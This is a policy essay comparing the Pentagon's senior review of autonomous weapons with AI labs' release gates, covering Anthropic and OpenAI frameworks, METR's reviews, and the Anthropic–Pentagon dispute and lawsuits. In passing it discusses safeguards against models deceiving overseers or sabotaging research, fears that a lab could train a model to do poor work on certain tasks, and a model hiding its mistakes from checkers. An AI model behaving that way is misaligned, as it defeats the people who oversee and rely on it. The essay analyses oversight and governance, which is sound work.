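Former officials disagree about how demanding the review is. Gregory Allen, who worked on AI at the Pentagon, called it "incredibly rigorous" in his 2022 article for CSIS. Horowitz calls it a "simple checklist, based on rules that already exist". He says the reviewing officials confirm that a weapon works as it should and complies with the law, which its developers should be able to show anyway. He doesn't think this unduly burdens any service.

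Allen and Horowitz may both be right. Even if the questions are familiar, the review can be hard to pass because three of the department's busiest officials have to be satisfied with the answers. They were also describing different versions of the directive, and Horowitz was trying to persuade the services that they had nothing to fear from applying.

If Horowitz is right, though, the review adds less than its reviewers' rank suggests. A weapon that has really met the ordinary rules should pass, and the review adds a check by people outside the service that it has. Horowitz also values the review as a reminder to senior leaders to take an extra look at weapons that might "raise eyebrows", and thinks troops will be more willing to trust a weapon that has been through it.

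Horowitz does expect the review to stop some weapons. He writes that a weapon troops couldn't use lawfully would fail the legal part. In a March 2026 interview with Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, he said it was hard to imagine weapons run by large language models passing the review. These are a former official's predictions, and he cites no weapon that the three officials have turned down.

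Scharre compares the directive to a traffic light that gives familiar uses of autonomy a green light and new ones a yellow light and a review. He adds that the policy doesn't settle whether the department would approve a weapon that met all the criteria, so he asked Kendall.

Kendall said he would look for compliance with the laws of war and for appropriate human judgment, but he hadn't worked out what appropriate human judgment required. On a visit to Israel, he had sat in a tank whose Trophy defense system automatically intercepted a rocket-propelled grenade. He wondered about a system that also fired back at whoever had launched the grenade, which might save the crew from a second shot but might also kill anyone else in the line of fire. When Scharre asked what to do when there isn't time for a person to decide, Kendall replied, "I don't think we've decided that yet." He hadn't needed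 to, because no sponsor had brought him a weapon that required a decision.

Critics doubt that the review is meant to block any weapons. Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Breaking Defense that the directive is "not a policy of self-restraint" and makes it easier for the United States to develop autonomous weapons. Horowitz would probably agree that it makes development easier, since he wants the Pentagon to adopt such weapons at "responsible speed". They disagree about whether a process designed to get good weapons approved can also be trusted to reject bad ones.

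Other critics worry about weapons that the three officials never see. Human Rights Watch wants to know which person or agency decides whether a weapon needs the review. Zachary Kallenborn, the outside analyst, illustrates the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles with an imagined robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon for self-defense. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them even though senior officials never had to approve the weapon, because almost any shot fired in enemy territory can count as defense.

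### Whether the review is binding

The public record doesn't support calling the senior review binding. The three officials can refuse a weapon, but they are not publicly known to have overruled a sponsor or made one change a weapon. According to the officials, nobody had used the review in its first six years.

The record doesn't show that the review is a mere formality, either. A long list of approvals would be the usual sign of that, but no approvals are publicly known. The directive seems to have restrained some developers, but the best-documented restraint came from people who misread it as a ban.

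The Pentagon could settle much of this without describing any weapons by publishing how many applications the three officials received each year, how many they approved or refused, how many sponsors withdrew after talking to the working group, and how many waivers the deputy secretary granted. Even one refusal that held against a determined sponsor would be better evidence than all that officials have said since 2012. A sudden rise in applications might tell an adversary that new weapons were coming, but the Pentagon could reduce that risk by publishing the figures two or three years late.

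## What the labs' release gates have decided

The AI labs have published far more about their release decisions than the Pentagon has about its weapons reviews. No safety framework is publicly known to have permanently stopped a release. But several models came out late, with extra safeguards, or only to selected customers, and the companies often went further than their written rules clearly required.

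| What happened | Case | Did the framework require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards added at release | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Probably, because Anthropic hadn't shown that the model was far enough below a threshold |
| Safeguards added at release | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Yes, once OpenAI had chosen to treat the model as High |
| Release restricted | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Apparently not, since Anthropic had no threshold for cyberattacks |
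| Work paused before release | GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | In part, since the Critical level calls for safeguards during development without specifying them |
| Training and launches delayed | Anthropic's next models, November 2026 | Apparently not, and Anthropic calls its steps voluntary |

### Safeguards added at release

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, under AI Safety Level 3, a tier of protection it had not used for any earlier model. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the old tier protected model weights from opportunistic thieves, while the new one had to protect them from sophisticated attackers who weren't working for a government.

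The new protections against misuse covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Classifiers, which are separate AI programs, scanned what users typed and what Claude wrote, and blocked a narrow range of dangerous material. Anthropic meant them to stop extended help with making a weapon, not single facts anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin.

Anthropic also protected the weights with more than 100 security controls. One of them limits how fast data can leave the secure computers, which works because the weights are so large. If a model's weights filled two terabytes and the limit were one gigabyte an hour, a thief would need about 83 days to copy them, and security staff would have that long to notice. Anthropic described its first limits as preliminary.

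Anthropic presented the stricter tier as a precaution, because it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed it. But it also said in its announcement that its policy required the tier for any model it had not yet found to be sufficiently far below the threshold. On that reading, Anthropic could either use the stricter tier or hold the model back until it finished the assessment. It chose to launch with the safeguards and keep testing, and said it might remove them if Opus 4 turned out not to need them.

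*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says Opus 4 triggered the protections after evaluators found that it might be able to help novices build bioweapons. This wording is starker, but the two versions are close, since "might be able to" means roughly that the company can't rule it out.

OpenAI faced a similar decision two months later, when it released ChatGPT agent on July 17, 2025. The agent could browse the web and carry out tasks on its own computer, and it was the first model OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the High safeguards anyway. Its framework requires those safeguards before release only for models at that level, so they applied because OpenAI chose that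 classification.

In 2025, each company was unsure whether its model had reached a threshold. Each erred on the side of caution but still released the product. Both have since released far more capable models.

### A model for chosen customers

In April 2026, Anthropic declined to put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Instead, it gave the model to selected organizations to secure their own software, in a program called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI, a research group, examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but said it was unclear how much better the model was in practice at finding them.

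Anthropic's policy doesn't seem to have required the restriction, because it has no threshold for cyberattacks. The company acted on a danger that its framework didn't list, which is the clearest evidence that a lab can hold back a product without a rule. The missing threshold also means that Anthropic could have sold the model to everyone without breaking its policy.

The restriction was temporary in practice. On June 9, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Defenders had about two months before the launch to patch their software, which may have helped considerably because attackers can't exploit a flaw that has already been fixed.

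The blogger Vonk (2026) mentions in passing, in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, that the US government had Fable 5 withdrawn that June. The claim is unconfirmed. If it is accurate, the government stopped the model after it had passed Anthropic's own release gate.

### Delays

On July 11, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release of a model to allow more safety tests. OpenAI planned to publish the model's weights, and Altman pointed out that it couldn't take them back afterward. The delay allowed a better test, in which OpenAI's researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, as a malicious user might. They concluded that even this version didn't reach the High level, and OpenAI released the model on August 5.

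OpenAI's pause over GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 was also short. The company announced that the model might have reached the Critical level, then released it within five weeks.

Anthropic announced the largest set of delays on November 30, 2026. Amodei described several separate steps, which news reports tended to treat as one. The company postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to use the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. In the announcement, quoted at length in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei attributes the delay to a higher standard of safety, not to any incident.

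Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The pause delayed some launches. Separately, the company had limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

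The pause on general release is the closest any lab is known to have come to blocking a release at its gate. Reviewers found a safeguard inadequate, and the lab held products back. Amodei didn't identify the models or say how long they had been held, so outsiders can't judge how much the lab gave up by waiting. He also said the pause would last only until the classifiers improve.

Other steps were probably expensive too. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders from the teams that build its models. The company had been listed on the stock market for 11 days, but investors didn't seem to mind, and its shares opened about 7 percent higher after the announcement.

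### What six weeks buys

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much the postponement would slow the arrival of dangerous AI. It uses a model by Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, of how quickly AI could take over AI research. The median estimate is a delay of two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

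Delaying pretraining by six weeks would set back progress toward dangerous capabilities by less than half a week, because Anthropic's researchers can go on running smaller experiments, improving their methods and training existing models further. When pretraining starts in January, they can use whatever they have learned. The delay could still have a large benefit if engineers use the six weeks to make the weights much harder to steal, even if the next model arrives almost on time.

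As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on improving future ones. This promise sounds smaller than the postponement, but it has a larger effect in the same forecasting model because it applies to every generation rather than just once. Lifland's group projects that, if Anthropic kept this up throughout the period of rapid progress, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

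Critics think even this is trivial. Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's proposals to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he thinks slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of runaway progress and the most dangerous systems. A 14-day wait for each generation would total 84 days.

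It is also unclear whether the postponement changed Anthropic's plans. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the next six weeks on later stages anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause announced so publicly. The risk of exposure is a real deterrent, but only if someone inside the company knew the original schedule.

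Amodei calls these steps "voluntary and unilateral", and Anthropic's policy seems to support this, because its firmest promise to delay depends on having no close competitor. In the same essay, Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, Anthropic had no duty to wait and can stop waiting whenever it likes.

### Releases that got ahead of the review

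The best-known case of a lab's model being used in a way that bypassed a release gate predates the current frameworks. In late 2022, Microsoft ran tests in India of a version of its Bing search engine that used an early form of OpenAI's GPT-4. A joint safety board of the two companies was supposed to approve such uses first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told The New York Times in June 2024 that it hadn't. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used OpenAI's technology, then acknowledged that they had and that the board hadn't approved them beforehand.

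The board had a rule, but Microsoft already had the model and could release it to users without asking. This is as if the surgeon in the opening hospital example could collect the robot before the finance office had paid.

In 2025 the usual complaint about model releases was missing safety documentation. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25 and published a safety report on it about three weeks later. It told TechCrunch that the first release was experimental and that a report would come when the model was generally available. That August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking a pledge made at an international summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

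OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, without a separate safety report. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model wouldn't get one because it wasn't a frontier model. That may have been correct, since OpenAI had more capable models at the time. A missing or late report doesn't prove that a lab skipped its tests. A late report mainly prevents outsiders from objecting while they could still affect the launch.

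In February 2026, the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for instance by deceiving its overseers or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI had launched the model without them.

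OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that had both High cyber capability and the ability to work independently for long periods, and it believed this model lacked the second. OpenAI is in the best position to know what it meant, but a reader who took the text at face value would have expected the safeguards, and a rule does little to restrain a company that can settle the rule's meaning after the launch.

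Anthropic's worst known lapse happened after it had made its release decision. The company's August 2026 Risk Report disclosed a gap in its classifiers that went unnoticed for 11 months, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The gap led Anthropic to a less favorable assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though it still rated that risk as low. The Pentagon's requirement to monitor weapons after fielding addresses this kind of failure.

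### Outsiders check Anthropic's reports

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports more closely than anyone else outside the company. In May, METR (2026) examined the part of the February report on automated research. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic based this partly on a survey of employees who used Opus 4.6.

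METR found that the survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and it proved little about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that AI could speed up research dangerously before fully automating it, a possibility missing from the argument. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion only because further evidence emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

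Anthropic seems to have been right about Opus 4.6, but it hadn't shown that when it let customers use the model. A release gate is meant to establish safety beforehand, so turning out to be right doesn't satisfy it.

The second report came out on August 14. It ran to 186 pages and revealed that Anthropic had an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed one section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

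For its next review, METR got much better access. From August 12 to October 29, a small team studied training data, staffing and scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models themselves. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, the team agreed that the company's models of July 15 had posed little catastrophic risk. But it thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

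The public version of the August report was firmer than the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, and added that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

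The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters only because the number decided whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold. The public sentence may have accurately stated the company's best guess, but it left out how close that guess was to the threshold and how unsure the company felt, which is what a reader would most have wanted to know.

### How fast is twice as fast?

The same day, METR published a longer study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

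The main benchmark analysis gave a factor of 1.9. Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), and the factor fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and it tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current increase to AI assistance. In informal polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but an engineer who sets up experiments quickly may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

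Even a doubling wouldn't necessarily cross Anthropic's threshold, which compares the current rate of progress with what it would be without AI. Suppose the rate has gone from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase. Without AI, the rate would be 1.2, so AI would have multiplied it by about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2). The real factor could be higher, because AI was already helping somewhat in the earlier period. 2024 and early 2025 may also have been a slow stretch for Anthropic, which would make the later rise look larger than it is.

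Readers can't settle these questions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely state its main conclusions and disclose where a redaction mattered, but acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment much more than it would have liked. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check.

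Anthropic's reason is serious. A detailed account of how one lab doubled its speed would show the others how to do the same, and faster rivals would increase the danger. But the same argument covers almost any evidence about AI research, and it gets stronger as the research gets more dangerous. The public would then see less evidence as its need to check the company's reasoning grew. A trusted reviewer with full access is the obvious solution, but Anthropic still decided which requests for information to grant and what METR could publish.

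The outside evaluator METR (2026) also examined Claude Mythos 5.2, one of that autumn's models, before its launch. It recorded its observations on September 23, based on access to the model and information from Anthropic. METR found the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR made these findings before the release decision, early enough for a gate to use them. Anthropic published them in its system card in November, after it had had a chance to edit the text and METR had approved the final version.

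### Anthropic meets its own threshold

On November 10, five days after METR's reports, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing for its coming share sale that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The company said it based the finding on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The policy allows a finding based on expected progress.

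This was the most important threshold finding Anthropic had made, but it required little of the company. Under version 3.4 of the policy, crossing the threshold doesn't by itself stop training, block a release or require a particular safeguard. The main consequence is that Anthropic must get a full external review if its public risk report omits important information, which it probably will, given how much the company redacted in November.

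The company must also explain in its next risk report why the benefits of going ahead justify the risk. It published the last report on August 14, so the next is due by mid-February 2027. The company would have to delay only if the conditions about competitors were met, and the main one is hard to satisfy in a race as close as the one Amodei describes.

It is also unclear whether these duties apply yet, because they mostly refer to models past the threshold, while Anthropic's finding was based on models it expected to build. The company could argue that no existing model has crossed the threshold and that the stricter rules will apply later. It is not known to have made that argument, and the November delays suggest that it took the finding seriously. A finding like this would have mattered much more under the first version of the policy, in which Anthropic promised to pause whenever safeguards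 fell behind.

### Early pressure or late approval

Defenders of the frameworks can point to work that the labs did because a gate was coming. Anthropic began building its Level 3 protections when its newest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need them, because the company expected a later model to need them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes this as preparation for near-future releases. The threshold gave engineers a deadline, and one of the controls, a limit on outgoing data, had the side benefit of forcing the company to learn how data moved through its systems.

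If gates mostly work like this, counting refusals is the wrong way to judge them, because a gate that never blocks a release may still have pushed developers to add safeguards. The argument would also apply to the Pentagon's review, but the labs have published dates and descriptions of the safeguards, and the Pentagon has not.

The objection to the frameworks is that executives seem to decide first and then fit the rules to their decision. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi predicts that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the lab will change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He also expects a lab to act as if a model had crossed a threshold when it plainly poses the danger the threshold was meant to catch. Mythos Preview fits the second prediction fairly well, since Anthropic restricted it without a threshold. The November 10 finding doesn't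 quite fit the first, because Anthropic admitted crossing a threshold, though by then the admission had few consequences under the policy.

The labs' safety frameworks seem to have influenced which safeguards they built and when, at least for biological weapons and the theft of model weights. There is much less evidence that the frameworks have influenced whether the labs release a model. In every case of restraint described here, the chief executive made or supported the decision. Nobody at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind is publicly known to have used a safety framework to overrule a chief executive who wanted to release a model, so there is still no proof that either the labs' gates or the Pentagon's are binding.

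Anthropic's postponed training run will give outsiders a little more evidence. According to CyberScoop, Amodei said the company could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". When he announced the delay, he gave no measurable standard for judging that progress. If pretraining starts on time, the safety and security work may have succeeded, or the company may have decided that six weeks was long enough.

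## When a frontier model is used in a weapon system

A frontier model that runs part of a weapon could be subject to both a lab's release gate and a review by the three Pentagon officials. Suppose the army gives a lab's newest model control of 40 drones and lets it find and attack enemy missile launchers in a set area without human approval. The lab has to decide whether to release the model, and the three officials have to approve the weapon unless an exemption or a waiver applies.

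Now suppose the army uses the same model at a headquarters to analyze drone video and intelligence reports and propose targets to an officer, who approves or rejects each one. The people near those targets are at risk if the model mistakes an ambulance for a missile launcher, but neither the senior review nor the lab's release gate is likely to check how often it does.

### Software that proposes targets

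If the Pentagon counts the headquarters software as part of a weapon, the weapon is semi-autonomous because an officer selects each target. It doesn't need the senior review but must still meet the directive's rules on testing and human judgment. If the Pentagon counts the software as a planning tool instead, the directive doesn't apply.

The officer's approval may not add much judgment. If the model proposes 300 targets in a ten-hour shift, the officer has two minutes to review each. If 2 percent of the proposals are wrong and the officer catches half of those, the army attacks three wrong targets per shift, even though a human selected each one.

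The Pentagon has already used many AI decision aids to plan strikes in the war in Iran, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told Air & Space Forces Magazine. Planners now ask software which targets to attack, which weapons to use and how to organize the attack. Clark pointed out that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise, who check one another's work. An AI system may account for the same factors, but people can hardly tell how it reached its answer. In March 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg made the intelligence and targeting software Maven Smart System a formal Pentagon program, according to CSIS.

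A lab's release gate doesn't test how accurately a model chooses targets. Anthropic's four thresholds, for example, cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage and automated research. A model could be far from all four and still be bad at telling vehicles apart. The lab would also struggle to test this well, because it doesn't have the military's classified imagery or know the rules for a particular operation.

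The military may also receive a version with different safeguards from the one sold to the public. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the government, describes Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. The commercial Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores the risk of each prompt, but it can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores. Anthropic limits military use only through contracts and has no technical means of enforcing those limits.

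Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new Claude model for military work before operational use. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of people. Tests like these could reveal that a model confuses ambulances with launchers. But they are separate from the senior review, so three senior officials don't have to agree that the results are good enough.

### Proposals to close the gap

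CSIS argues that the software between sensor and strike should be treated as a weapon system in its own right. The directive already defines an autonomous weapon by what it does, CSIS says, so it shouldn't matter whether a drone or a program commanding a thousand drones selects and engages the targets. Rules that applied only to drones would not cover the software that makes the decision to attack.

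The proposal is less clear about software that only makes suggestions. CSIS's new definition still covers only systems that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator", which would leave out the headquarters tool as long as an officer approves each attack. But CSIS also says the directive should cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which could include the tool. The Pentagon would have to choose between these readings.

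CSIS recommends that the military experiment with autonomy now rather than slow down, because Russia is learning from each use of its autonomous weapons in Ukraine. It also wants the government to own the software that directs the force, so that a chief executive's decisions can't disrupt it. That software changes constantly, so deciding which updates need a new senior review could be even harder than for a single munition.

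Just Security instead proposes finer definitions. Its example is "agentic warfare", a term the company Scale AI uses for AI agents that plan and carry out several steps and offer commanders courses of action. It isn't clear which of the directive's categories, if any, these agents belong in, so Just Security wants the Pentagon to specify this for each kind of system and setting. That would help Congress and the companies understand what they are arguing about. But it wouldn't guarantee a review, since the Pentagon could label the headquarters tool as exempt.

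The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defense bill comes closest to covering the tool. It would have the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. The guidelines would cover mission planning, target development, "weaponeering" (matching weapons to targets) and recommendations to attack. Software that materially influences a decision would be covered even if an officer gives final approval.

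Clark called the provision a "big change", but it would have the Pentagon write its own guidelines, not seek anyone's approval. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supports congressional oversight but worries that restrictions won't loosen fast enough as the technology improves. The Senate committee's draft requires target-selection records, which could let an investigator find out why the model proposed the ambulance as a target.

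The House and CSIS proposals could work together. The House's guidelines would apply as long as officers approve each target, and CSIS's definition would involve the three officials if the military stopped requiring that approval. This transition matters because a service could remove the requirement by changing a software setting, long after it had bought the program as a planning aid.

### Anthropic's two limits

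American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the California court's order, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon didn't treat those limits as a security problem at first. It gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

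That fall, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop its limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every department contract for AI services.

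Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged drafts with Amodei. He is also one of the directive's reviewers, and he might find it awkward to reject a weapon built around a model he had fought to get without limits.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to an Anthropic executive's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since forcing Anthropic to provide Claude implies that the department needs a model that the label would treat as too risky to use.

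Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to defense. The formal designation followed in early March, and the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove the company's products.

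### Who decides what a model is fit for

Anthropic's argument about weapons was mainly technical. Amodei told Michael that the company's training and testing had not shown Claude to be safe for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He said the limits were based on knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and that Anthropic wasn't second-guessing how the department ran its operations. On surveillance, the company argued that existing law wasn't written to address what AI makes possible. For example, a model could combine millions of records, each legal to collect, into detailed profiles of people who aren't suspected of anything. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

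The Pentagon's main argument was about authority. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Elected leaders and the officers under them, not company executives, answer for military operations. Commanders also need to know that a tool they plan a mission around will work when the mission starts. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If so, that would have been unworkable in combat.

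Michael also gave security reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation, and that Anthropic's attitude had become "increasingly hostile". He added that the company's leaders had questioned a use of Claude that the contract allowed. Amodei had told the department that the company had no objection to that use. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage limits.

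The Pentagon and Anthropic may have been closer on autonomous weapons than they sounded. Horowitz, a former official, doubted that a weapon run by a large language model could pass the senior review. If he was right, the three officials would have refused the same weapon that Anthropic's terms prohibited, and the dispute was about who had the authority to refuse it.

"All lawful uses" protects a supplier less than the directive would, because using a model in a weapon that skipped the senior review under a waiver could still be lawful. So a lab that accepts the phrase because it trusts the directive is relying on a rule that its customer controls.

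### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the government had used two different laws against it.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 of title 10, on the Pentagon's purchases for sensitive systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | Blocked the government's measures on March 26 | Refused to suspend the designation on April 8 |
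| Final ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, August 27 | For the Pentagon by 2 to 1, September 25 |
| Main reasoning | The government punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had no real evidence of a sabotage risk | The secretary acted within his authority when he weighed the risks of a new technology |

The California court examined the claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off, and found it undisputed that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it to the Pentagon's systems. A delivered model doesn't change by itself, and to update it Anthropic has to train a new model and replace the old one. The government gave up most of its argument about remote access and conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust the company.

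Officials' behavior also weakened their case. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. The government later discussed using Anthropic's Mythos model in sensitive work, which was inconsistent with suspecting the company of sabotage. The court said the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier but couldn't impose sweeping penalties on a company for criticizing it.

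The appeals court deferred more to the department. In April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform certain national security functions. The decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its use in defense work, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

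Fear of a hidden design change is harder to dismiss than fear of an off switch, because a lab could train a model to do poor work on certain tasks and the Pentagon's tests might miss it. But this risk applies to every lab whose models the Pentagon buys. In the May hearing, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic had given much the same reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach" and later dissented.

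On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending in late November. Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own supply chain, even though another court has held the broader campaign against Anthropic unlawful.

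### The new terms for vendors

The president wrote the Pentagon's concern into general policy while the lawsuits were under way. NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum that ordered an update of the directive, also requires national security agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the rule as a ban on "kill switches", with loss of the contract as the penalty.

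Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The rule also covers subcontracted work, so a lab can't avoid it by selling its model through a larger defense firm. A single disagreement shouldn't be enough, though the memorandum sets no minimum number for a pattern.

Under NSPM-11, an agency may make exceptions when it needs a company for national security, for example to test a model, share intelligence on threats or continue an urgent operation. Each exception can last at most one year, and the head of the agency must personally report it in writing within 30 days to the president's assistants for national security and for science and technology. These limits make it harder for an agency to keep a supplier that resists the government's terms. The directive's waiver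 has no such time limit, and adding one would make it harder to keep an unreviewed weapon.

It is unclear whether a usage limit like Anthropic's would break the new rule. A promise in a contract doesn't give a company the technical ability to prevent anything, and the memorandum doesn't explicitly mention usage limits. But the law firm Crowell & Moring, in its client advice *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), reads the memorandum as ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. A cautious company would probably assume the same and drop its limits before being asked.

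### When a lab wants its model back

Labs rely partly on being able to withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. If a lab discovers after release that a model sometimes hides its mistakes from the people checking its work, it can remove the model from its public service within hours. But if the military runs a copy on its own systems, the lab can only report the problem and offer a replacement, and the Pentagon decides whether to stop using the copy.

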